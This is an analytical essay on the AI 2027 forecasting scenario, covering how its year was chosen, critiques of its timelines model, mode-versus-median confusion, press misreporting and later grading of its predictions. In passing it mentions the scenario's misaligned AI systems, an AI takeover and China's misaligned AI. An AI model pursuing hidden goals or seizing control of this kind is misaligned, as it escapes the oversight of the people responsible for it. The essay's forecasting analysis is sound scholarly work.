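According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions and then brought in Alexander to help turn them into a narrative. A reader could easily conclude that the team calculated the forecasts first and wrote the story from the results. Kokotajlo described a messier process in the discussion under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. After comparing memories with Lifland, he wrote that they had worked on the story and the supplements in parallel and edited both for months. The supplements affected the story to different degrees:

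| Supplement | Effect on the story, as Kokotajlo and Lifland remember it |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The team copied the results into the story from early 2024 on |
| AI goals | Early versions decided which goals the AI systems have |
| Takeoff | Helped to choose the milestones and how much AI speeds up research at each; may also have changed the pace |
| Security | Confirmed that the theft of the model was likely and informed the cyberattacks |
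| Timelines | A crude early version helped to set the year; the published version served mostly as a check |

The title depends on the timelines supplement, which in its published form had little influence on the story.

### Where the year came from

A median year is the year by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the authors' past medians for AGI. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 since December 2022, so the team set the story in 2027 when they began the first draft in January 2024. Lifland's median at the time was 2038.

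Lifland explained Kokotajlo's reasoning to AXRP. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require it to notice its mistakes, change its approach and keep making progress over many steps. Companies had done little training for this, and he thought scaling that training up by a few orders of magnitude might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI would still have room to improve after 2027. These were informed judgements, supported by what Kokotajlo called a "very crude, handwavy version" of one of the later models.

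In February 2025, two months before publication, his median moved to 2028. He said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing for the timelines supplement, which Jurkovic co-wrote. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided that this would take too long and would hardly change its implications. In a story this detailed, changing the year would change almost everything else, including the number of chips, the power supply and the lead over China, and the decisive months would fall in an American presidential election campaign.

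So the research that readers took as the basis for 2027 had moved the lead author away from that year. It moved Lifland closer to it. His median went from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 in December and 2031 at publication, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. The gap between the two medians shrank from eleven years when the drafting began to three when the story came out.

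Lifland said that the whole team regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely. The choice of year was still mainly Kokotajlo's. If they had used the median forecast Lifland held in January 2024, the same method would have produced a story called AI 2038.

### What the timelines model could support

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. They wrote the supplement with FutureSearch, a forecasting company. They assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no major supply disruptions. The results are therefore projections, as climate researchers use the word.

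AI 2027 used two models. The simpler one extends a trend in "time horizons" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that an AI completes with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months from 2024. The other model starts from the date when AI reaches top scores on a set of AI research tasks and adds the estimated time needed to close the remaining gaps between such tests and real work.

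The forecasters then adjusted the results for whatever the models left out, such as politics and the economy. The version of the supplement titled *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* gives three adjusted forecasts with wide ranges, and Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, identifies which forecast belongs to whom:

| Forecaster | Median for a superhuman coder | Range |
|---|---|---|
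| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than all three medians. The year was based on Kokotajlo's judgement, but the supplement did not contain a forecast by him.

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the models. One objection is especially relevant to the date. Lifland and Jurkovic gave almost half the weight in the simpler model to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together add up to a finite time:

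4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months, the time horizon is infinite, whatever it was at the start. Suppose that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, which was roughly Lifland's estimate. The calculation below leaves out the model's other adjustments and compares two starting points:

| Horizon at the start | Each doubling 10% faster | Every doubling takes 4.5 months |
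|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 months | 73 months |
| 1 second | 42 months | 117 months |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that can do only one-second tasks reaches the goal five months after one that can do 15-minute tasks. METR had measured what AI can do today, but the date depends very little on that. It depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, which nobody had measured.

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that their argument for the curve had been underdeveloped, but they now thought the curve deserved more than the 45% weight they had given it. An AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, they argued, and growth at a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. They also expect the later doublings to be easier, because an AI that can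 carry out a 1,000-year project already has most of the skills it needs for a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require many new skills.

This is a reasonable argument that growth will speed up at some point, but it doesn't show whether a superhuman coder would arrive in 2027 or, say, 2035. Lifland told AXRP that it is very hard to set the shape of the curve, and that people disagree wildly about how capable an AI has to be to take over coding.

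titotal also found a bug in the code that estimated how much AI would speed up its own development. Fixing it moved the median of the simpler model back by nine months. After the team had dealt with all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small changes of its own, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500.

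The two sides disagreed about how people should use a flawed model. titotal thought that people should not base decisions on a model unless it has strong theoretical support or matches past data well. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that people cannot avoid such decisions. Someone considering law school has to assume something about how long lawyers will be in demand, and in their view "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They had published the model to explain why they found 2027 plausible.

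A 30% chance is enough for that limited purpose, but it gives little reason to favour 2027 over later years. It also covers all the time up to December, while the story needs the superhuman coder by March, so the chance of that is lower. With Lifland's settings, the original versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but he put his own at 2030 because the models might be flawed or leave something out.

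In the discussion under Mowshowitz's post, Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure built the website, called the timelines supplement a sanity check that had only "vaguely informed" the scenario. Kokotajlo thought this was somewhat accurate but said it undersold the supplement's influence. He added that the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. But 2028, 2029 and 2030 were plausible too, so a wide range of years would have passed that test.

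The team also put much less work into the model than into the scenario, about 5% as much by one author's estimate in the same discussion. The team had sent the model's write-up to reviewers of late drafts of the scenario, but almost none of them seemed to have looked at it, and nobody raised titotal's objections. The long list of reviewers on the website is therefore evidence that many experts read the scenario, but not that they checked the calculation behind its date.

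### What the authors claimed

On the front page of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess" about the effects of superhuman AI and write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They also describe it as one of many possible futures. In the first footnote at publication, they explained that the scenario depicted "something like our mode" (the modal year, or single most likely year) and that their median date for AGI was somewhat later.

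These statements are consistent, but a reader needs the footnote to understand the rest. Someone who sees "best guess" above a story set in 2027 will probably assume the authors expected AGI by then. Their medians were 2028 and 2031, so they thought it more likely to come later. The footnote also gave no probability for the modal year and did not mention that the lead author's median was 2028. Kokotajlo said he had posted about the change and explained the difference between the mode and the median in an interview with the journalist Kevin Roose. He had not expected people to attach so much importance to it.

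In November 2025, after months of misunderstandings, the team added a note to the main text of the front page. They wrote that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". Two months later, the AI Futures Project wrote that it had never been confident about 2027 and that news articles had wrongly compared its old modal year with new medians. It also acknowledged that it had not reported the old medians very prominently.

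The authors were more confident about the story's events in 2025 and 2026 than about later ones. They based those two years mainly on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up its own development, which they considered much less predictable. In the story, AI takes a year to go from roughly matching a research engineer to surpassing all humans at everything. They thought this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. On the *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project describes April 2027 as the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

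When the story came out, Lifland told the columnist whose article appeared in The Star, "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging." That version is simpler and easier to remember, but his later description to AXRP, a story as plausible as possible for its level of detail, is more accurate.

### How the most likely year can be improbable

The mode and the median are the same for a symmetrical bell curve. Forecasts for a new technology are usually lopsided because it cannot arrive before today but could take many decades. The long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode.

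An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that a forecaster in April 2025 describes the wait for AGI with a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative and have a long tail. The median wait is 3.2 years, and the spread, called sigma, is 0.8. The forecaster then gives a chance of about two in three that the wait will be between 1.4 and 7.1 years. The standard formulas for a lognormal distribution give the mode and the mean:

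Mode = median × e^(−sigma²) = 3.2 × 0.527 = 1.7 years

Mean = median × e^(sigma²/2) = 3.2 × 1.377 = 4.4 years

Counting from April 2025, the mode falls around the start of 2027, the median in mid-2028 and the mean in the second half of 2029. All three describe the same forecast. The chances for each calendar year are:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
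|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 19% | 23% |
| 2027 | 20% | 42% |
| 2028 | 15% | 58% |
| 2029 | 11% | 69% |
| 2030 | 8% | 77% |
| After 2030 | 23% | |

Under this forecast, the most likely single year for AGI to arrive is 2027, with a probability of one in five. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is 42%, and the chance that it arrives later is 58%, so if 2027 ends without AGI, the more likely outcome will have happened. Even so, a 42% chance is too large to dismiss for an event with such consequences.

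The modal year alone doesn't show how confident a forecaster is. Suppose another forecaster has a median in mid-2031, close to Lifland's at publication, and a sigma of 1.0. This forecaster's most likely year is still 2027, but with a probability of only about 10%. Both forecasters could honestly put their names to a story set in 2027 and call that their modal year, although one gives it twice the probability the other does.

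The year in the title also covers several milestones, from the superhuman coder in March to superintelligence in December, and a forecaster can have a different mode and median for each. Lifland thought that Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence might have been 2030 even when his median for AGI was 2027. If so, the story put superintelligence earlier than its lead author's median from the beginning.

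### What detail costs

The calculation so far covers only the year, but the story also contains a theft, a leak, a committee and a particular set of AI goals. Ten independent steps, each 80% likely, have about an 11% chance of all happening, and the same is true of connected steps if each is 80% likely given the ones before. The steps in AI 2027 are strongly connected. Lifland expects that if full automation of coding comes early, superintelligence will follow quickly, since both would mean that AI needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared. Adding a connected event lowers a story's probability less than adding an unrelated one, but every uncertain step still lowers it.

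For a ten-step story to be as likely as not, each step would have to be about 93% likely given the earlier ones. Some of AI 2027's details are far less likely than that. The team had to choose specific goals for its misaligned AI, and Lifland recalled giving that choice a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. If nine steps are each 80% likely and one is 15% likely, the whole story has about a 2% chance.

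Lifland accepts that many of the details are unlikely but thinks they are useful because other people can dispute or build on a specific guess. A vague statement is more likely to be true but less informative. He also thinks that many people discuss an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. The team's failed attempts to write a more robust hopeful ending support his case for detail, because the team learned something about world politics from them that it would not have learned from a general statement such as "governments may slow down AI".

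This defence justifies including the details as hypotheses, but it doesn't make them forecasts. Readers cannot easily tell from the prose which details the team believed. *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain's research speed, which was based on months of work on trends, in the same confident present tense as the leak to the *New York Times*.

Lifland's other reply concerns surprises, such as his extraordinary event with a 3% chance in any month. Suppose there are five independent events like that. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the author should expect about five surprises (5 × 33 × 0.03), and the chance of having none is less than 1%. Yet choosing the most likely outcome every month produces a story with none. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more "crazy things", although critics could then have called each one absurd.

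The same problem can affect dates. Suppose a project has four stages, each with a 70% chance of taking six months and a 30% chance of taking eighteen because of an unforeseen difficulty. An author who writes the most likely version of each stage will finish the story after 24 months. But the chance that all four stages go smoothly is 24%, and the median completion time is 36 months, a year later than in the story.

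AI 2027 did not build its calendar this way, since it began with Kokotajlo's median. Surprises can also speed up research. But anyone who writes a future month by month, asking what would happen next, will probably leave out delays that are unlikely in any single month.

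## How AI 2027 was reported, cited and graded

AI 2027 drew more attention than its authors expected. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. He said the name was one reason so many people focused on when AGI would arrive. He had hoped readers would write alternative scenarios, but the few they submitted disappointed him.

### What readers in Washington took from it

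Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his New York Times podcast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). The newspaper published the transcript on 15 May 2025 under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance did not name AI 2027, but he almost certainly meant it.

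Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up enslaved to AI that China controlled. The exchange shows that Vance had read the scenario and connected it with the arms race, but not that he believed its date or that it changed any policy.

A critic who writes as SE Gyges cited this answer as evidence that readers widely took AI 2027 as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and as a warning about competition with China instead of unsafe AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues had written on the front page that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation". One vice president's answer is weak evidence of how people in general read it, and Vance may already have been worried about Chinese competition, as US officials had been for years. A commenter also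 replied to Gyges that Vance had at least not ruled out a pause. The story does give Gyges some support, because the race with China drives much of the plot and China's AI is misaligned in both endings, while America's is safe in one.

The advocacy group Center for AI Policy published *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) on the same day as AI 2027 and called the scenario "a timeline we need to take seriously". The group asked how likely the scenario was but gave no probability. It mentioned the authors' uncertainty, then pointed to recent news of fast progress. It then called for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems, which it had already recommended to the Trump administration, and argued that the United States must act now "whether superintelligent AI systems emerge in one year or ten". If that is right, the case for audits barely depends on the 2027 date, and the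 group could have made the same case with Lifland's median of 2031.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks the influence went much further. His first response, *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, compared the story's style to a thriller. Later in 2025, he wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its "entire national policy" on an unsound idea and that many of the scenario's talking points had reached Washington. He names no law, executive order or hearing that relied on the scenario. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also predicted AGI within five years, so officials who expected AGI soon could have got the idea from them.

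### "Officially postponed"

Marcus was reacting to a post by Kokotajlo in November 2025. Kokotajlo wrote that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication, and that they were now "a bit longer still". He now estimated that AGI would arrive around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

Marcus announced that the scenario's co-creator had postponed it. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods". His complaint would be fair if somebody had told him to expect AGI in 2027. The authors had not, though he could easily have got that impression from the title and the press coverage.

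The change was smaller and began earlier than the reaction suggests. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and the end of 2029 by August 2025. So roughly three quarters of the move to 2030 happened at least three months before anyone called it a postponement. The team added its clarifying note to the front page later in November.

Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. But Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, so he thought it about as likely as not. Marcus then ruled out AGI during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, but Kokotajlo's forecast did not support that either. In early 2026, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%.

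Marcus made a better argument in his first critique, where he allowed that the scenario was conceivable but thought the future was vastly more likely to go differently. He was right about the story as a whole, because it contains so many details. But the full story would be just as unlikely to match events if AGI did arrive in 2027, so his argument is not about the date.

### The reported delay of January 2026

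At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model. News outlets then reported that Kokotajlo now expected the end of the world to come later. Headlines included the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* and eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026). The AI Futures Project published a list of errors it had found in reports by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*.

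It accused the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* of implying that the team had been confident about 2027. The *Washington Post* had compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median. The *Post* and three other papers had compared the old modal year with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. That output is a different kind of number from a mode or a median. Setting each stage of a model with several uncertain stages to its median does not generally give the median result, for the same reason that the four-stage project in the previous section took longer than its most likely version.

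The same four papers also attributed the model's results to the better-known Kokotajlo, though the results came from Lifland's settings. The model's website used Lifland's settings by default, with a note saying so. The team has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

These mistakes matter because they change the size of the "delay" a great deal. The table uses forecasts for AGI and treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year:

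| Comparison | Earlier figure | Figure in early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal year with modal year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median with his own median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Modal year with Kokotajlo's median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Modal year with Lifland's median, taken for Kokotajlo's | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

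Only the first two rows compare equivalent figures. The last row is an illustration, because the newspapers used the model's output with Lifland's settings rather than his overall forecast. It shows how two small confusions can make a change look three times as large as it was.

Some of the reporting was careful. The Irish Examiner reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding and that some of the team had longer timelines. Anyone who read that far got a fair account, but only after seeing a headline that attributed a delay to an expert.

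### How the presentation invited the mistake

The critics have a good case that the team is partly responsible for this, because the title AI 2027 will make most people think of a prediction for 2027. The team held a survey to choose the name, and Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027". His third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", had no year in it, and he later said it was the only one of the three that, in hindsight, would have been better than the title they used.

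In the subtitle of his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander allowed for 2028. But in the summary he wrote that the team thought coding agents "will finally be good enough" in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, with superintelligence following by early 2028. He gave no probability for this, and readers who took the summary as a forecast read it correctly.

The scenario's authors also differed over how fast it was compared with their own expectations. In a reply to *My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list of forecasts on the forum LessWrong, one of them wrote that AI 2027 had been at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he thought there was about a one in five chance that AI would progress that fast or faster. 2027 could still be the most likely single year, but few people would guess those odds from the words "best guess".

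### Kokotajlo's forecasts, with the milestone named

Much of the confusion comes from comparing dates for different milestones. An Automated Coder is AI that codes so well that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. It should arrive before AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher, which the team began to emphasise later in 2026, falls between the two. A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

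| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Human-level AI | about 2070 (inferred) |
| Early 2020 | Human-level AI | about 2050 (inferred) |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 |
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | 2027 |
| February to April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 |
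| November 2025 | AGI | around 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The two rows for January 2026 give the same forecaster's medians for AGI and for Automated Coder, which are about a year apart. Anyone comparing his January AGI median with his April Automated Coder median would conclude that his forecast had moved two and a half years earlier, when each median had moved by about a year and a half.

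The biggest changes in the table came long before AI 2027. Between 2018 and late 2022, Kokotajlo's median moved about four decades earlier. The famous delay moved it two and a half years later, and newspapers reported that delay when his median was at its latest point since 2020.

### Back towards 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained the first move to earlier dates. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete had kept growing fast with new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle with 80% reliability, from tasks that take a skilled human three years to tasks that take one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at a constant four months each,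 this change alone brought the date forward by about six months.

Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. His and Kokotajlo's medians were still two years apart, but both had moved earlier for largely the same reasons.

The next large revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, which measures time horizons, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

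All the forecasters on the team now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65%. Several simple extrapolations put the researcher milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

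Most of these methods are not independent evidence. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report the biggest influence on their forecasts, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. The team also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Outside forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility", the opposite of the previous winter's mistake. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave more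 than a 50% chance to AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave it about 20% and had a median of 2040 for full automation.

Patel then summarised Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence "next year". The team's published forecast was weaker, since it gave roughly even odds of AGI before 2028, and superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. The headline of Croxton's article for the news site Defense One, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), kept the uncertainty by stating that superintelligent AI "may" arrive as soon as next year.

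### How the authors graded the story

The story's accuracy has to be judged against events, not by whether a forecaster has changed their mind. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". If the story has AI reaching some level after ten months and it actually takes fifteen, the pace is 10/15, or 67%.

The AI 2027 team found in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the non-numerical predictions were on track. Averaging over categories of predictions gave 58 to 66%, the range the team preferred, while treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July, new data suggested a pace of about 75%, and in August the team put it at 70 to 90%.

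| | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| China begins to nationalise its AI research | mid-2026 | no sign of it by August 2026 |

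The team said its biggest error was about public attention to AI. Polls had not shown AI becoming more important to people as fast as in the scenario. They wondered whether the measure was a poor one, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before, but they had chosen it themselves.

A pace of 65% does not mean that 35% of the predictions were wrong. It means that events take about one and a half times as long. Starting from April 2025 and dividing by the pace gives these dates for the story's milestones:

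| Constant pace | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | late May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 70% | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 65% | March 2028 | May 2029 |

However, the pace is unlikely to stay constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought slower growth in computing power and staff would delay the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They then moved their forecasts earlier because of the speedup METR reported.

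### Whether the grades can be trusted

The forecasters themselves decided which of their predictions to count, how to measure them and how to average the results. The result for time horizons depends heavily on the choice of curve. AI was progressing at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. A reader can reasonably hold them to the published curve.

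In August the team also removed from its list the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on track. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for estimating the current pace, but the rise from 65% to 70–90% may come partly from this change, not only from faster progress.

The AI 2027 team graded themselves harshly on the speedup of AI research, which matters more to the rest of the story than any benchmark. They estimated that it had advanced at only about 17% of the story's pace, mainly because they now thought the initial speedup was smaller than they had assumed. Nine months later, METR estimated that a closely related measure was five months ahead of the story. The speedup is evidently one of the hardest quantities in the exercise to measure.

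People outside the team have done some scoring, though little of it is fully independent. In autumn 2025, a LessWrong reader calculated that AI had nearly reached the story's August benchmarks in late September, after about five months instead of four, or around 80% of the predicted pace. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, analysed a public forecasting survey whose respondents made the same kinds of error as the story. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual best was 81%, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

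FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines supplement, noted in a six-month retrospective that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. This comparison is more useful than a grade from a critic who never gave a date, because FutureSearch had committed to a forecast in advance. Progress in 2026 has been closer to the faster forecasts, although no superhuman coder had arrived by the team's November update.

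### Were short timelines discredited?

The broadest outside test is by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

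Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

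Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts. His figure for its overall pace, 70 to 90%, comes from the AI 2027 team, so it adds no independent support, but the revenue comparison does. Despite its reputation for extreme speed, the scenario had the largest AI company earning only a little more than half of what Anthropic earned in September 2026.

Long timelines did worse than short ones on most of the measures Todd examined, so it is hard to maintain that events have discredited short timelines. But his review tests forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, and AGI has not arrived, so nobody has yet been right about its date. Todd and most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Todd's numbers are all consistent with the view that AGI is far away because tests are easier than real jobs.

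### One date against many

Marcus declared the scenario postponed more than a month before 2026 began. A forecaster had changed his mind, but no date for AGI had passed. If 2027 does end without AGI, how much should that count against a forecaster with short timelines?

Take the invented forecaster from the previous section, who gave AGI a 42% chance by the end of 2027, and a sceptic who gave it 2%. A reader who begins by trusting them equally can compare the probabilities they gave to what happened:

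| Outcome | Probability from the short-timeline forecaster | Probability from the sceptic | Reader's new trust in the short-timeline forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2027 | 58% | 98% | 37% |
| AGI by the end of 2027 | 42% | 2% | 95% |

The missed date lowers the reader's trust modestly, from 50% to 37%. The sceptic took a much greater risk, since AGI in 2027 would leave almost no reason to trust the sceptic's forecast.

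Many smaller predictions can provide much more evidence. Suppose the two forecasters disagree about ten benchmark results due in 2026, with the first giving each a 70% chance and the sceptic 30%. A single success raises the reader's trust in the first forecaster from 50% to 70%. If seven of the ten come true and the results are independent, the odds in the first forecaster's favour become (70/30)⁷ × (30/70)³, or about 30 to 1, and trust rises to 97%.

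Real results are not independent, because one better model can raise a dozen scores at once. Ten successes may therefore be only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. The results also mainly test the chapters on 2025 and 2026, not the later ones, in which AI speeds up its own development. RCP8.5 also matched emissions for years, but the pathways had not yet diverged enough for the match to be strong evidence. METR's November estimate is more informative about the later chapters than any benchmark score because it concerns the speedup itself, but it covers a single company and is very uncertain.

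## Whether disclaimers change how readers take a scenario

The AI Futures Project added its note about the date seven months after it published AI 2027. *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), by the small investment research firm Citrini Research, had a disclaimer in its preface from the first day: "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." Citrini posted the piece on the newsletter platform Substack on Sunday, 22 February 2026. On Monday, the shares of several companies named in it fell 6 to 9%.

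### The memo from 2028

Most of the text is an imaginary memo dated 30 June 2028. US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The trouble starts when AI tools let companies write their own software, or credibly threaten to, which forces software suppliers to cut prices. The suppliers and their customers lay off staff and spend the savings on more AI. Laid-off professionals spend less, so other firms lose revenue and replace staff with AI too.

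In the memo's scenario, a small loss of jobs has a large effect because well-paid people do so much of the spending. The top 10% of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. AI assistants also shop for their users, picking the cheapest delivery app and avoiding card fees. In 2027, software companies default on their loans, and the losses reach the life insurers that funded those loans. By mid-2028, investors have begun to doubt that people with excellent credit records will repay their mortgages.

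The memo's form works against the disclaimer. It is written in the past tense and includes real companies with their ticker symbols, invented Bloomberg headlines, and an invented remark by Kevin Warsh as chair of the Federal Reserve, a post he did not yet hold.

At the end of its scenario, Citrini Research reminds readers that it is still February 2026 and says it is certain some of these events will not happen. It is "equally certain that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate", and it expects human intelligence to lose some of its economic premium. These are predictions about the trend that drives the whole story. A careful reader could conclude that the firm stood by the scenario's general direction but not its dates and figures.

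Still, the disclaimer was probably sincere. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, acknowledged that its model portfolio was not designed for a financial crisis, according to the investment news site Oninvest.

### What happened to share prices

The S&P 500 fell by 1% on Monday, 23 February, and the Dow Jones index by 1.7%. Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, for Fortune, attributed the panic to two sources, "one real and one fictitious". The real source was trade policy, and the fictitious one was Citrini's memo. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on Friday, and by Saturday he had announced new ones of 10% and then 15%. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, for the Associated Press, explained the same day's fall without mentioning the memo.

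Several of the biggest falls also had separate explanations. The figures below come from Choe, The Edge Singapore and CNN, as quoted by the blog Observational Epidemiology (2026).

| Company | Fall on 23 February | What reporters connected it with |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic said its coding tool could modernise COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | Anthropic's new tool for finding security flaws |
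| KKR | 8.9% | Citrini's memo |
| American Express | 7.2% | Citrini's memo |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Citrini's memo |
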